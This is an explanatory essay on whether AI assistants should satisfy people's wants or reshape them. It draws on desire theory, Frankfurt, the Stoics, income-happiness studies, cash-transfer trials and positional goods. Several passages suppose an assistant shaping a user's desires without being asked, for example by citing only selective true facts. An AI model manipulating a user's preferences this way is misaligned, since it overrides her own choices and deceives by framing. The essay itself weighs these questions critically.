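# Should AI systems satisfy human preferences or reduce wanting?

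## What is the choice between satisfying wants and changing them?

When people want something they do not have, they can either get it or stop wanting it. Philosophers have argued about this choice since antiquity, mostly as a question of how to live one's own life. Anyone who tries to help someone else also faces it, and that now includes the makers of AI systems.

A woman who lives with her husband and son in a two-room flat might tell an AI assistant that she wants a bigger home but cannot afford one. The assistant could help her get one by going through her budget, looking at cheaper districts, and drafting a letter asking for a raise. Or it could help her stop minding the flat she has by asking what she likes about it, suggesting that she give up browsing property listings at night, and mentioning that her friends with houses spend two hours a day in the car.

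In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, the philosopher Alexandra Zinke describes satisfying a desire as making the desire and the world match, which can be done by changing either one. If Ann is holding a banana but would rather have an apple, someone can give her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. The difference between the two methods hardly matters with fruit, but it seems very large if Ben is starving and the choice is between giving him food and trying to make him want to die.

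Zinke criticises preference utilitarianism, the view that an action is morally good if it brings about the most preference satisfaction overall. Its defenders usually assume that we should satisfy preferences by changing the world. Zinke points out that the view doesn't require this, because it counts only the amount of satisfaction. In the extreme case, it would seem to favour a machine that made everyone want whatever is already the case. She also notes that one can change both the world and people's preferences. A good deal of ordinary help probably does both, as when the woman finds a flat with one more room and gives up on the garden.

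We can call the two approaches supply and preference shaping. Supply means raising people's welfare, or how well their lives go for them, by giving them more of what they already want. Preference shaping means influencing what they want.

### Desire, satisfaction and frustration

A desire is an attitude of favouring some state of affairs. It is also called a "want" or a "preference", the latter mostly when someone ranks options. In everyday speech people want things, such as tea or a house, but most theorists take the object of a desire to be a state of affairs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives a reason. If Nora wants tea, owning a cup that she never drinks would not satisfy her, and neither would drinking one years from now. She wants to drink a cup of tea soon. Similarly, a family that wants "a bigger home" may want to live somewhere with a second bedroom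 before their son starts school.

Philosophers disagree about what desire is. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A rival theory holds that it is to be disposed to feel pleasure when the thing seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. On other theories, to desire something is for it to appear good to one, and on holistic theories, it is to have enough of all these tendencies together.

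The two theories differ on what it takes to remove a desire. Suppose that after some weeks with the assistant, the woman would do nothing to get a bigger home, even if an easy chance came up, but still feels a pang whenever she visits her sister's house. Her desire is gone according to the action-based theory, but according to the pleasure-based theory she still has it and has only stopped acting on it.

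In the sense that matters here, a person's desire that *p* is satisfied if and only if *p* is true. Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, calls this the standard view and defends it. The person need not know that *p* is true or feel anything about it. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, quotes a well-known case from Derek Parfit, in which Parfit meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger later recovers, which satisfies Parfit's desire even though the two never meet again and Parfit never hears of the recovery.

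A person can also feel satisfied without getting what she wants. If an estate agent wrongly tells the woman that the house is hers, she will be delighted, even though her desire is still frustrated. A desire is frustrated whenever what the person wants is not the case, whether or not this upsets her. So "helping her stop minding" could mean two different things. She might stop wanting a bigger home, or she might still want one but no longer be upset about not having it. In the second case, her desire remains frustrated.

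People rarely state their desires in full, which is one difficulty for the standard view. If Nora wants tea and gets tea that is stale or laced with arsenic, she may protest that she has not got what she wanted. Farokhi Kakesh discusses this as the problem of underspecification and argues that the standard view survives it. Anyone who tries to satisfy another person's desires faces the same problem in practice. A woman who asks for a house with a second bedroom may well not want one under a flight path.

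### What an AI system can do about a desire

Faced with the woman's request, the assistant has at least five options, which it can combine:

- supply what she wants, by finding a bigger home within her means or a way to raise them;
- inform her, for instance about what a mortgage would cost over thirty years, and leave the conclusion to her;
- add a desire, say for living within walking distance of the city centre, which her present flat already satisfies;
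- weaken her desire for a bigger home, so that it loses out to other things she wants;
- remove that desire altogether.

Informing is the hardest of these to classify because it aims at her beliefs, but changing a belief can also change a desire. A desire is intrinsic if a person wants the thing at least partly for its own sake, and instrumental if she wants it as a means to something else. A rational person who wants one thing and comes to believe that another would help bring it about will normally come to want the other too, and she will normally stop wanting it if she loses that belief. Perhaps the woman wants a second bedroom only so that her mother can stay. If the assistant finds out that her building has a guest room for rent, she may stop wanting a bigger home, and she will still have a place for her mother. Her want would have changed in the service of a deeper one, and it would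 be odd to call that manipulation.

If she wants space for its own sake, it is less clear that facts can change what she wants. Philosophers disagree about whether reasoning can produce new intrinsic desires at all. An assistant can also shape preferences while saying only true things, if it always cites figures about heating bills and never any about children who have room to play.

Adding a desire and satisfying it gives the woman one more satisfied want but no fewer frustrated ones. Weakening a desire is harder to recognise than it sounds. On the usual account, the stronger of two desires is the one a person would act on if she believed she could satisfy either but not both, other things being equal. But sleep and mood can change how much a desire moves someone without changing how much she wants the thing. Most desires are also inactive most of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's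 example is Ben, who wants new skates for two or three months but thinks of them only now and then. Philosophers call this a standing desire. An assistant that changed the subject whenever housing came up might keep the woman's desire from troubling her for weeks without weakening it, and the desire could trouble her again the next time she tripped over the pram in the hall.

### Desires about desires

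People also have desires about their own desires. Harry Frankfurt made these central to his account of what a person is in a 1971 article, which course notes from Pomona College explain step by step. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or by extension not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt also describes a narrower kind, the second-order volition, which is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act.

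Frankfurt distinguishes second-order desires from second-order volitions with the example of a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand it, but does not want to end up taking the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, by contrast, wants the drug but also wants that desire not to govern him. When it does, he can say that the force moving him is not his own. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, takes the drug without ever considering whether he wants to want it.

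Second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, complicate the division between satisfying wants and changing them. The woman might write, "I wish I could stop wanting a house like my sister's." Weakening her desire for the house would then give her something she wants. Or she might see her wish for a bigger home as part of looking after her son, and want to keep it however much it bothers her. An assistant that talked her out of it would then frustrate her desire to keep it.

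Her reasons for a second-order desire also matter, since most such desires seem to be instrumental. A man may want not to act on his urge to shout at a drunk in the street merely because he does not want rocks thrown at his window. Similarly, the woman may want to be rid of her desire because it spoils her evenings, and would happily keep it if she had the money. Second-order desires also do not offer complete protection, because someone can change them too. Zinke observes that a person who wants to change Ann's preference, against her wish to keep it, could start by changing that wish.

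### Three theories of welfare

Whether any of this helps the woman depends on what welfare is. In 1984, Parfit sorted theories of welfare into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against this division but describes it as the standard one.

Hedonism is the theory that welfare consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes Jeremy Bentham's simple version, in which the value of a pleasure depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts.

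Desire theory is the view that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of their desires, in the factual sense given above. Most of its defenders hold that the stronger a desire is, the more a person benefits from its satisfaction and the worse its frustration is for them. Economists gave the theory much of its standing, because they found pleasure hard to measure but could observe what people chose.

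According to objective-list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Knowledge and friendship are common examples. Some defenders say these things are good because they perfect human nature, and others offer no single explanation.

### The older advice to change oneself

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles claims that to truly live, a person should let his desires grow as large as they can and then satisfy them all. Plato has Socrates attack this view. Many ancient teachers advised changing desires instead. Epicurus taught people to cut back their desires, the Buddhist tradition taught them to extinguish desire, and the Stoics taught them to desire only what they could not fail to get.

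In *The Handbook*, the Stoic Epictetus says that people are disappointed when they fail to get what they desire and wretched when they run into what they want to avoid. Someone who wants to avoid sickness, death or poverty therefore depends on luck, unlike someone who wants to avoid only things under his own control. So Epictetus advises people not to demand that events happen as they wish, but to "wish them to happen as they do happen", and then "you will go on well". Watanabe (2020), in *Let Things Happen as They Happen*, connects the Greek verb translated as "go on well", which means to flow smoothly, with the early Stoics' description of happiness as a smooth flow of life.

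Epictetus taught that it is foolish to wish for your wife and children to live for ever, and that it is better to die of hunger free from grief and fear than to live in affluence with a troubled mind. In his sixth-century commentary on *The Handbook*, quoted by the podcast Stoicism On Fire, Simplicius set out an objection. Earthquakes, plagues, the sacking of cities and unjust killings all happen, and only a malevolent person would wish for them. This is a good objection to fitting every desire to the facts, because people are right to want some things to be different, and a person who gave up those desires might be calmer but morally worse.

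Descartes adopted a milder rule in his *Discourse on the Method of Rightly Conducting the Reason* (1637). His third maxim was that he should try to master himself before he tried to master fortune, and so should "change my desires rather than the order of the world". Robertson (2020), in *The Stoicism of Descartes*, finds the maxim markedly Stoic in character, and Descartes credited the method to earlier philosophers. He argued that the will pursues only what the understanding presents as somehow attainable. If we see all external goods as equally beyond our power, we will miss the ones we lack no more than we now regret not owning the kingdoms of China or Mexico. A sick man will no more desire health than he now desires a body as incorruptible as diamond. On this account, a change in belief removes the desire, so the method is close to informing.

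Descartes counts what we fail to get as impossible only "when we have done our best in things external to us". By that rule, the woman would ask for the raise and look at the cheaper districts before she came to see the bigger home as being as far out of reach as China or Mexico. He also admits that learning to see things this way takes long discipline and repeated meditation.

Both men advised people on changing their own desires. A pupil who follows such advice chooses to do so, knows what she is doing, and can stop. None of this is guaranteed when an AI assistant changes someone else's desires.

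### Value, effectiveness and permission

Discussions of the woman's case tend to run together three questions that have different kinds of answer.

What would make her life better is a question of value. To answer it, we suppose that each effort has succeeded, so that in one future she has the bigger home and in another she is content without it, and then judge which life is better for her. Theories of welfare are meant to help us make that judgment.

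Whether either approach would work is a question of fact. The bigger home may please the woman for a year before she gets used to it. The conversations about contentment may fail, or their effect may fade within months. Zinke sets these difficulties aside because, she argues, how demanding it would be to change preferences in practice is irrelevant to a principle that only evaluates outcomes. That is reasonable for Zinke's purpose, but an assistant choosing what to do for the woman has to consider them.

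A theory of welfare does not settle what the assistant is permitted to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being points out that one can consistently hold both that some things are good for people who do not want them and that nobody may interfere with people's lives for their own good. Even if the woman would be better off without her desire, and the assistant could rid her of it in ten conversations, doing so unasked could still be wrong. The assistant could also be permitted to help her buy a bigger home that would add nothing to her life, because she asked and the decision is hers.

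A preference utilitarian will resist separating value from permission in this way, since on that view the right action is the one that produces the most satisfaction. The facts are a separate matter even on that view. Anyone else who argues that the assistant should talk her out of a new house because people soon get used to their new houses must also show that a home she has got used to does her no good, and that it is the assistant's place to change her mind.

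## Does getting more of what one wants stop adding to welfare?

A second bedroom might help the woman in the two-room flat a lot. A third would probably help her less, and a ninth might not help her at all. Returns diminish when each further unit of a good adds less to welfare than the one before. Satiation is the point at which more of the good adds nothing. People often confuse the two, but returns can keep shrinking without ever reaching zero, and supplying more looks pointless only if they reach it.

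Getting more of a single good commonly stops adding to welfare at some point. Hardly anyone would be better off for a fortieth glass of water in one day. Most of the research is about income, which is a harder test because people can spend it on whatever they want next.

### Smaller gains without a ceiling

Economists often describe the link between income and welfare with a logarithmic relation:

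W = a + b ln(income)

Here W is a person's welfare, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from data, with b above zero. If income doubles, W rises by b ln 2, or about 0.69b, whatever the starting income. A raise from $20,000 to $40,000 a year therefore adds as much welfare as a raise from $200,000 to $400,000, even though the second raise is ten times as large. Ten gains of this size take ten doublings, which multiply income by 1,024, so someone earning $30,000 a year would need about $30.7 million a year.

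The welfare gained from an extra dollar is roughly inversely proportional to income, so a dollar adds ten times as much for a person on $20,000 as for a person on $200,000. Where this relation holds, returns diminish steeply but never reach zero. It cannot hold without limit for survey answers, because the response scale has a maximum.

Researchers cannot observe W directly, so they ask people about their lives. Some ask how people feel right now, which is close to what a hedonist means by welfare. Others ask how satisfied people are with their lives, or whether their lives have a purpose. The answers don't establish whether people's desires are satisfied in the factual sense, so for a desire theorist they are only indirect evidence of welfare.

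### The $75,000 plateau

The best-known claim of satiation comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton. In 2010 they published an analysis of more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of US residents, which asked whether people had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry and sadness during much of the previous day. Average happiness rose with log income up to about $75,000 a year and then stopped rising. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that average happiness kept rising in a straight line with log income to well beyond $200,000. He had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale.

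Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) then reanalysed the phone data together in *Income and emotional well-being* and found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent of people. They ranked the people in each income group by happiness and compared those at the same rank across income groups. At the 15th percentile, the slope of happiness on log income was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, too small to distinguish from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slopes were 1.33 below $100,000 and 1.21 above it. At the 85th, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below.

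Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because they asked yes-or-no questions. People with high incomes averaged 89 percent of the maximum score for positive feelings, so the questions could identify miserable people but couldn't distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy.

Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the misery that remains above an income of $100,000 may be of kinds that money does not relieve, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. If so, people at the plateau still have unmet desires, but more money would not satisfy them, as with a widower who earns $300,000 and wants his wife back.

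Even where happiness keeps rising with income, it rises slowly. The correlation between average happiness and log income was 0.09, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000, or a little over one point for each of roughly four doublings of income. Kahneman and Deaton had found that a fourfold difference in income had about the same effect as a weekend, and less than a third of the effect of a headache.

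Capra and Kniesner (2025), in *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, take the reanalysis as evidence that an extra dollar is worth no less at high incomes than at low ones. The reanalysis doesn't support that conclusion for people in the middle of the happiness distribution. If the slope on log income stays the same, a dollar at $200,000 adds a quarter as much happiness as a dollar at $50,000. For the two to add the same amount, the slope would have to be four times as steep at the higher income.

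### The very rich

Few surveys reach people with incomes far above $500,000. Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compares 33,269 Americans on a wide range of incomes with two wealthy samples, one of 49 people and one of 2,129. The 49 came from the 1983 Forbes list of the richest Americans, and each was worth more than $125 million, according to Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues. On a seven-point scale of life satisfaction, people on low incomes averaged just above 4 and the wealthy close to 6, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton. That difference is about 58 percent of the distance between the low earners' average and the top of the scale.

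Killingsworth also found that the gap in well-being between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. He concludes that people on middle incomes are nowhere near the peak. This is compatible with steeply diminishing returns. If a low income is $25,000 and a middle income is $75,000, income triples between them. On the logarithmic relation, a gain in well-being three times as large takes three more triplings, to about $2 million a year. The people on the Forbes list could probably have drawn more than that from their fortunes. Their 49 answers from the 1980s are weak evidence on their own, but the larger sample also scored high.

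### Satisfaction and meaning

In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* (2025), the economist Betsey Stevenson considers how well-being would change if artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at intellectual tasks) made societies much richer. Across countries, average life satisfaction rises linearly with the log of national income per person, with a correlation of about 0.8. The correlation among individuals is much lower, at 0.09, partly because other individual differences that affect happiness mostly cancel out in national averages. Within each of the 25 largest countries, richer people are also more satisfied, and the slopes are similar. Stevenson finds no clear point of satiation, though she adds that this does not prove there will never be one.

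The pattern for meaning is different. When Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning, those in poorer countries said yes more often. Stevenson cites the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, who found that this negative link with income disappears once they take religiosity into account. Feeling proud of something one did yesterday, or having done something interesting, is also only weakly related to national income. In Japan, people with higher incomes report a little more *ikigai*, the sense of having something to live for, but volunteering and community life matter much more. Stevenson concludes that income alone adds very little meaning.

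In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, the economist Ioana Marinescu stresses that the negative link between income and meaning is only a correlation. She also discusses Stevenson's earlier finding that American women became less satisfied with their lives over several decades as their economic position improved. Mothers with jobs and mothers at home both reported the decline, and Marinescu suspects the cause is a new expectation that women should have a successful career as well as a successful family. If she is right, people's rising expectations of themselves could cancel out the gains from a higher income.

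All these figures come from comparing different people or different countries. Good health and cheerfulness may raise people's incomes, and education may raise both income and satisfaction. We also can't learn what happens to one person whose income doubles by comparing people on $50,000 with people on $100,000. We can learn even less from this comparison about what happens when everyone's income doubles at once. Average happiness in some rich countries has stayed flat while incomes grew.

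### Giving people money at random

Randomised trials can test whether money causes a change in welfare. Researchers choose the recipients by lot, so any later difference between recipients and others comes from either the money or chance. But the trials cover only a small part of the income range. Most recipients had little money to begin with, and the payments have rarely more than doubled their income.

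*Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) followed 107 people in Germany who received €1,200 a month for three years and 1,580 who did not. At the start, all of them were between 21 and 40, lived alone and had net incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month. The payments raised recipients' incomes by 46 to 110 percent. Relative to the control group, their life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Their sense of purpose rose by 0.25, although this result was weaker when the researchers did not adjust for differences at the start. An index combining mental health, purpose and satisfaction was 0.38 higher during the payments and still 0.36 higher 18 months after they stopped.

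About a quarter of the difference in life satisfaction came from a decline in the control group, whose members knew they had missed out. Bohmann and colleagues think disappointment is an unlikely explanation and point instead to what recipients did with the money. They saved more than a third of it, gave away 7 to 8 percent, spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends and felt more in control of their lives. Recipients' extra satisfaction with their income halved over the three years, but most of their other gains lasted.

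American results have been much less encouraging. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes et al., 2024) compared 1,000 low-income adults who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. Those who received the larger payments were much less stressed and distressed in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second. Over the whole period, the results rule out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.03 standard deviations.

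In *How effective is more money*, Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues tested one-off payments of up to $2,000, about two months' income for the Americans in their trial. Experts and members of the public predicted gains of 0.16 to 0.65 standard deviations, but recipients reported none. Jaroszewicz and colleagues find their data most consistent with the explanation that getting some money, but not enough, made people more aware of the gap between what they had and what they needed.

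A more recent trial in California had better results. The City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026) covers a programme that paid 150 people $1,000 a month for two years. Recipients scored 14 percent lower than the control group on a scale of psychological distress after one year and 10 percent lower after two. Their stress was also lower at 6, 12 and 18 months, but the difference was not statistically significant at 24 months, when the payments were ending or had just ended.

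*Giving people money helped less than I thought it would*, a journalist's overview in The Argument, describes the large American trials as consistently failing to find lasting gains. Satiation doesn't explain this, because the recipients still had plenty of unmet wants that money could buy. More than a quarter of the people in Miller and colleagues' trial had skipped medical care they needed because of the cost, and around 60 percent of recipients in Alameda were short of food even while receiving the payments. These people were also worse off than the Germans, so the logarithmic relation would lead us to expect them to gain more, but the Germans gained far more.

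Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the Germans gained more because each controlled the money alone, whereas the American households averaged three members, and because German health insurance and welfare benefits already covered many basic needs. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, lists small payments and small samples among the possible reasons for the American results. Miller and colleagues' finding is precise, so small samples cannot explain it. The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026), a review of more than 250 American pilots, reports the largest effects during transitions such as a birth or a serious illness. If that is right, a trial that pays everyone the same amount every month will average a few large benefits with many small ones.

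Miller and colleagues acknowledge that cash may greatly improve recipients' welfare by letting them buy what they value most. A desire theorist would agree, regardless of how the recipients scored on a stress scale.

### Would cheap goods exhaust people's wants?

The trials and surveys don't cover people nearly as wealthy as some expect AI to make everyone. Stevenson quotes Elon Musk's prediction that "everyone can have whatever goods and services they want". In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes forecast that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century and that people might work fifteen hours a week. His argument depended on absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have. He expected these to be met soon, in the sense that people would prefer to give their further energies to other things.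 He thought relative needs, which are needs to be above others, might never be satisfied.

This is a weaker condition than satiation. A person may prefer a free afternoon to more money even though the money would do her some good. But the logarithmic relation does not predict even this much. Suppose that someone works h hours at an hourly wage w, and that the burden of the work is c(h). Her welfare is then

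a + b ln(wh) − c(h) = a + b ln(w) + b ln(h) − c(h)

Her choice of hours does not affect b ln(w), the only term containing the wage, so the best number of hours is the same at any wage. If her wage goes up eightfold, each dollar is worth an eighth as much to her, but an hour's work earns eight times as many dollars. She would work less if the extra income arrived without work, as a dividend from AI companies might, because an hour's wages would then add proportionally less to what she already had.

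Income per person in the United States and Britain has risen into the range Keynes forecast. Stevenson notes that working hours in rich countries fell over the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but full-time work is still far from fifteen hours a week. The people in the German trial worked about 37 hours a week when it began.

One explanation is that new goods create new wants; nobody in 1930 wanted a smartphone. Stevenson describes how wants can also grow without any new object. When washing machines and vacuum cleaners reached American homes, people came to expect cleaner houses, whiter laundry and more elaborate meals, so housework did not shrink at once. In 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on it, more than mothers and fathers together spend now. She expects that AI in offices will similarly lead people to demand more polished work, and get it faster, before it frees much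 time.

A defender of Keynes could answer that people's underlying wants have hardly changed. People want a smartphone largely for company, information and amusement, which they already wanted in 1930. On this view, people acquire more instrumental desires, but their intrinsic desires remain few and could still be met. The housework example is harder to explain this way, because people's standards for satisfying the same want rose as the means of satisfying it improved.

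John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that if production creates the wants it satisfies, we cannot justify more production by saying it meets an urgent need. Friedrich Hayek replied that almost all wants beyond food, shelter and sex come from living among other people. Nobody is born wanting to read novels, but that does not mean novels are worth little. Hayek seems right that the origin of a want does not show that satisfying it is worthless, but a want that grows as fast as the supply can leave a person as far from satisfaction as she was before.

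Cheap goods would still leave many wants unmet. The woman may want her mother to live nearby or a friend to have time for her, and she can't buy either.

### From satiation to changing wants

Complete satiation would be an odd reason to change what people want, because someone who had everything he wanted would have no frustrated desires to remove. The argument for changing wants applies only to people who still want more of something that would not make them better off. The income studies have not identified such people. The closest candidates are the unhappy minority with high incomes, and they may well want things other than money.

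Diminishing returns are well supported, but they most directly favor changing who gets the supply. Under the logarithmic relation between income and well-being, moving a dollar from someone with an income of $200,000 to someone with $20,000 adds ten times as much well-being as it takes away. Stevenson draws this conclusion about the gains from AI, which she thinks could raise average well-being a lot if they are widely shared. Changing what is supplied may also help. If a headache affects well-being more than three times as much as a fourfold difference in income, curing headaches is a good way to help well-paid people who get them, and it gives them something they already want.

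Advocates of preference shaping would also have to show that it adds more to welfare than satisfying preferences does for the same effort, and studies of income do not measure that. This would be harder to show if AI made production cheap. Doubling someone's income to add one point of happiness is not worth twenty years of overtime, but it is worthwhile if AI provides the income at almost no cost.

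The case for changing wants is stronger when nothing can satisfy the want, as with the widower, or when the want keeps growing with the supply, as with the ever whiter laundry. It is weakest for people who have little, because getting more adds most to their welfare. The evidence on income therefore gives an assistant more reason to help the woman in the two-room flat find a second bedroom than to help her sister, who already has a house, find a bigger one.

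## How much of wanting depends on other people?

The woman in the two-room flat wants a house like her sister's. If she just wants more rooms, her sister's house doesn't matter to her. But she may mind having a smaller home than her sister. In that case, a second bedroom will help less if her sister also builds an extension. A preference about how one's position compares with other people's is called a relative preference.

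In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch gave the name "positional goods" to goods whose value to a person depends on how much of them other people have. Claassen (2009) explains that Hirsch had two groups of goods in mind. People want some goods as a mark of distinction, like a luxury watch that would no longer set its wearer apart if everyone wore one. Other goods suffer from congestion, like a quiet beach that gets worse as more people visit.

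Economic growth can't give everyone these goods. The encyclopedia entry *positional economy* points out that however productive a country becomes, not everyone can be president of the company or have a ticket to the Super Bowl. The limit is strictest for rank itself. In a town of 1,000 households, exactly 100 can be in the richest tenth, so a household that enters that group pushes another out. Hirsch, in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, concludes that people's wishes to stand out, to get into places closed to others and to hold the top posts will outlast any rise in output. This differs from the satiation of a single good like water, because any one person can still gain by moving up, even though more supply stops helping people as a whole.

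### What happens when all incomes double

Economists often add other people's income to the logarithmic relation between income and welfare:

u = ln(own income) − γ ln(average income)

Here u is a person's welfare, and γ (gamma) measures how much other people's income matters to her. If γ is 0, she doesn't care what others earn. If γ is 1, only the ratio of her income to the average matters. When all incomes double, the rise in her own income adds ln 2, or 0.69, to her welfare, and the rise in the average subtracts 0.69γ. Her welfare therefore rises by 0.69 if γ is 0, by 0.35 if γ is 0.5, and not at all if γ is 1.

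| Change in welfare when | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| only her income doubles | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| all incomes double | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0 |
| all incomes but hers double | 0 | −0.35 | −0.69 |

The top row is the same for every γ, so someone who gets a raise may learn nothing from it about how much she would gain if everyone got one. How much an AI assistant helps someone can also depend on whether other people have one. A buyer benefits if her assistant helps her win a bidding war for a house. If every bidder has an equally good assistant, still only one of them gets the house, and the price is probably higher.

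### Choices, neighbours and ranks

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked 257 people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year and others $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. About half chose the first world, where they would be poorer but earn more than others. When a person moves from the second world to the first, the formula subtracts ln 2 because her own income halves and adds 3γ ln 2 because others' income falls to an eighth, so she should prefer the first world only if γ is above one third. Far fewer respondents chose to be ahead of others when asked about vacation time, and more did when asked about physical attractiveness. The choices were hypothetical, though, and it is easier to give up $50,000 when no real money is involved.

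In a 2005 study, Erzo Luttmer compared the self-reported happiness of about 10,000 Americans, interviewed in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s, with average earnings in their local areas. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings went with about the same loss of happiness as an equal fall in one's own income, which puts γ close to 1. The link was stronger among people who often socialised with their neighbours, as one would expect if comparison caused it.

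Akay and Kartal (2026) give one of the newest estimates in *Stick and Stay, Make it Pay?*. They followed 28,754 Germans between 2000 and 2019 and compared each person with people of the same sex and a similar age and education in the same federal state. On a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, the coefficient was 0.141 for the log of a person's own income and −0.119 for the log of the group's average. The ratio of their sizes gives a γ of about 0.84. Doubling one person's income would raise her life satisfaction by about 0.10 points, but doubling her whole group's income would raise it by only about 0.015.

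The statistical uncertainty in the group coefficient alone means γ could be anywhere from about 0.5 to a little over 1. Akay and Kartal also caution that their estimates are not fully causal, since something that raises a group's income may affect its members' satisfaction in other ways. And they control for whatever happened to all Germans in a given year, so their estimate of γ comes from comparing groups whose incomes grew at different rates. Using it to predict the effect of an AI boom that enriches everyone is an extrapolation.

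Experiments can separate the effect of comparison from these other influences. For *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?* (2025), Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues invited 20,000 Finns aged 35 to 45 to a survey, which 6,642 started. Participants guessed where their income ranked in several groups. The researchers then told randomly chosen participants their true rank in one group and told a control group nothing. Learning that they ranked 10 percentage points higher among people their age than they had believed raised participants' satisfaction with their income by about 0.11 standard deviations. Rank within an occupation, education level or municipality also affected satisfaction, but national rank had no detectable effect.

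The effects on overall life satisfaction were smaller and mostly not statistically significant, although Xu and colleagues could not rule out sizeable ones. This matters for the formula because u is supposed to represent a person's welfare, and someone can be annoyed about her salary without her life going any worse.

The Finns reacted about equally strongly to good and bad surprises, but bad news had the larger effect in a 2012 study by David Card and colleagues. They told randomly chosen University of California employees about a website listing their colleagues' pay. Employees who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied, but those who earned more did not become more satisfied. If that pattern is common, comparison makes people worse off on average, because they lose more from being behind than they gain from being ahead.

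### When other people's success is good news

In 1973, the economist Albert Hirschman described a driver stuck in a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane starts to move, he feels better because he expects his own lane to move soon, and he becomes furious only if it doesn't. Claudia Senik found this "tunnel effect" in Russia in the 1990s, where people were more satisfied with life when others like them had higher incomes. The economy was changing so fast that a colleague's raise may have been the best evidence people had about their own prospects.

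Akay and Kartal find something similar in Germany among people who describe themselves as patient. For impatient people, the coefficient on the group's income was −0.221, so large that they would be less satisfied if everyone's income rose in proportion. For patient people it was −0.018, too small to distinguish from zero. It was positive, at 0.091, for the patient people whose incomes were furthest below their group's average, and Akay and Kartal suggest that these people take others' success as a sign of what they could achieve. The average γ of 0.84 is far from the figure for either half, since dividing the coefficients separately gives about 1.7 for the impatient half and 0.1 for the patient half.

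Richer neighbours can also help in practical ways. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) distinguishes four ways other people's income affects us: through public goods, the cost of living, expectations about our own future income, and direct feelings such as envy or altruism. In American data, higher incomes within a person's own ZIP code were associated with greater well-being, and higher incomes across the wider metropolitan area with less. This may be because nearby neighbours help pay for good parks and schools, while a rich region mostly brings higher rents. The ZIP code result conflicts with a simple reading of Luttmer, although his local areas were much larger than ZIP codes. A γ estimated from where people live therefore combines envy with the effect of higher rents, which an assistant would not reduce by talking someone out of her envy.

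### Wants that people learn from others

Other people also affect what we want. Galbraith argued that production creates the wants it satisfies in two ways. People see what others buy and come to want it too, and producers use advertising and salesmanship to create demand for what they make. He imagined a man visited every morning by demons that give him a passion for silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. We might admire the factory that kept him supplied, but we would also ask whether it would be better to restrain the demons. If the factory had sent them, its output would be no evidence that he was better off than a man with no demons and fewer shirts.

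Hayek called Galbraith's argument a non sequitur. He pointed out that people learn to want novels too, and argued that Galbraith had confused influencing wants with determining them. Each producer is one influence among many, including rival producers, friends, schools and books, and none of them can determine what a person will want. This is a fair reply to Galbraith's view that producers control what consumers want. It would be weaker against a single AI adviser that talked to someone every day and could predict what would persuade her.

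It also leaves out a distinction we can draw from Hirsch's work. Someone who learns to love novels gains without taking anything from other readers, and she may gain more if her friends read them too. But if she learns to want the handbag that only a few people can get, she can satisfy that want only while others go without. People learn both wants from others, so that origin can't explain why the handbag is a worse want to encourage.

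In *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction*, Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues (2019) tested whether advertising makes whole countries less satisfied. They combined advertising spending in 27 European countries between 1980 and 2011 with survey answers from slightly over 900,000 people. They adjusted for income, unemployment, personal characteristics and lasting differences between countries, and found that when a country's advertising rose, its life satisfaction tended to fall over the next few years. They found no evidence that falling satisfaction predicted later advertising.

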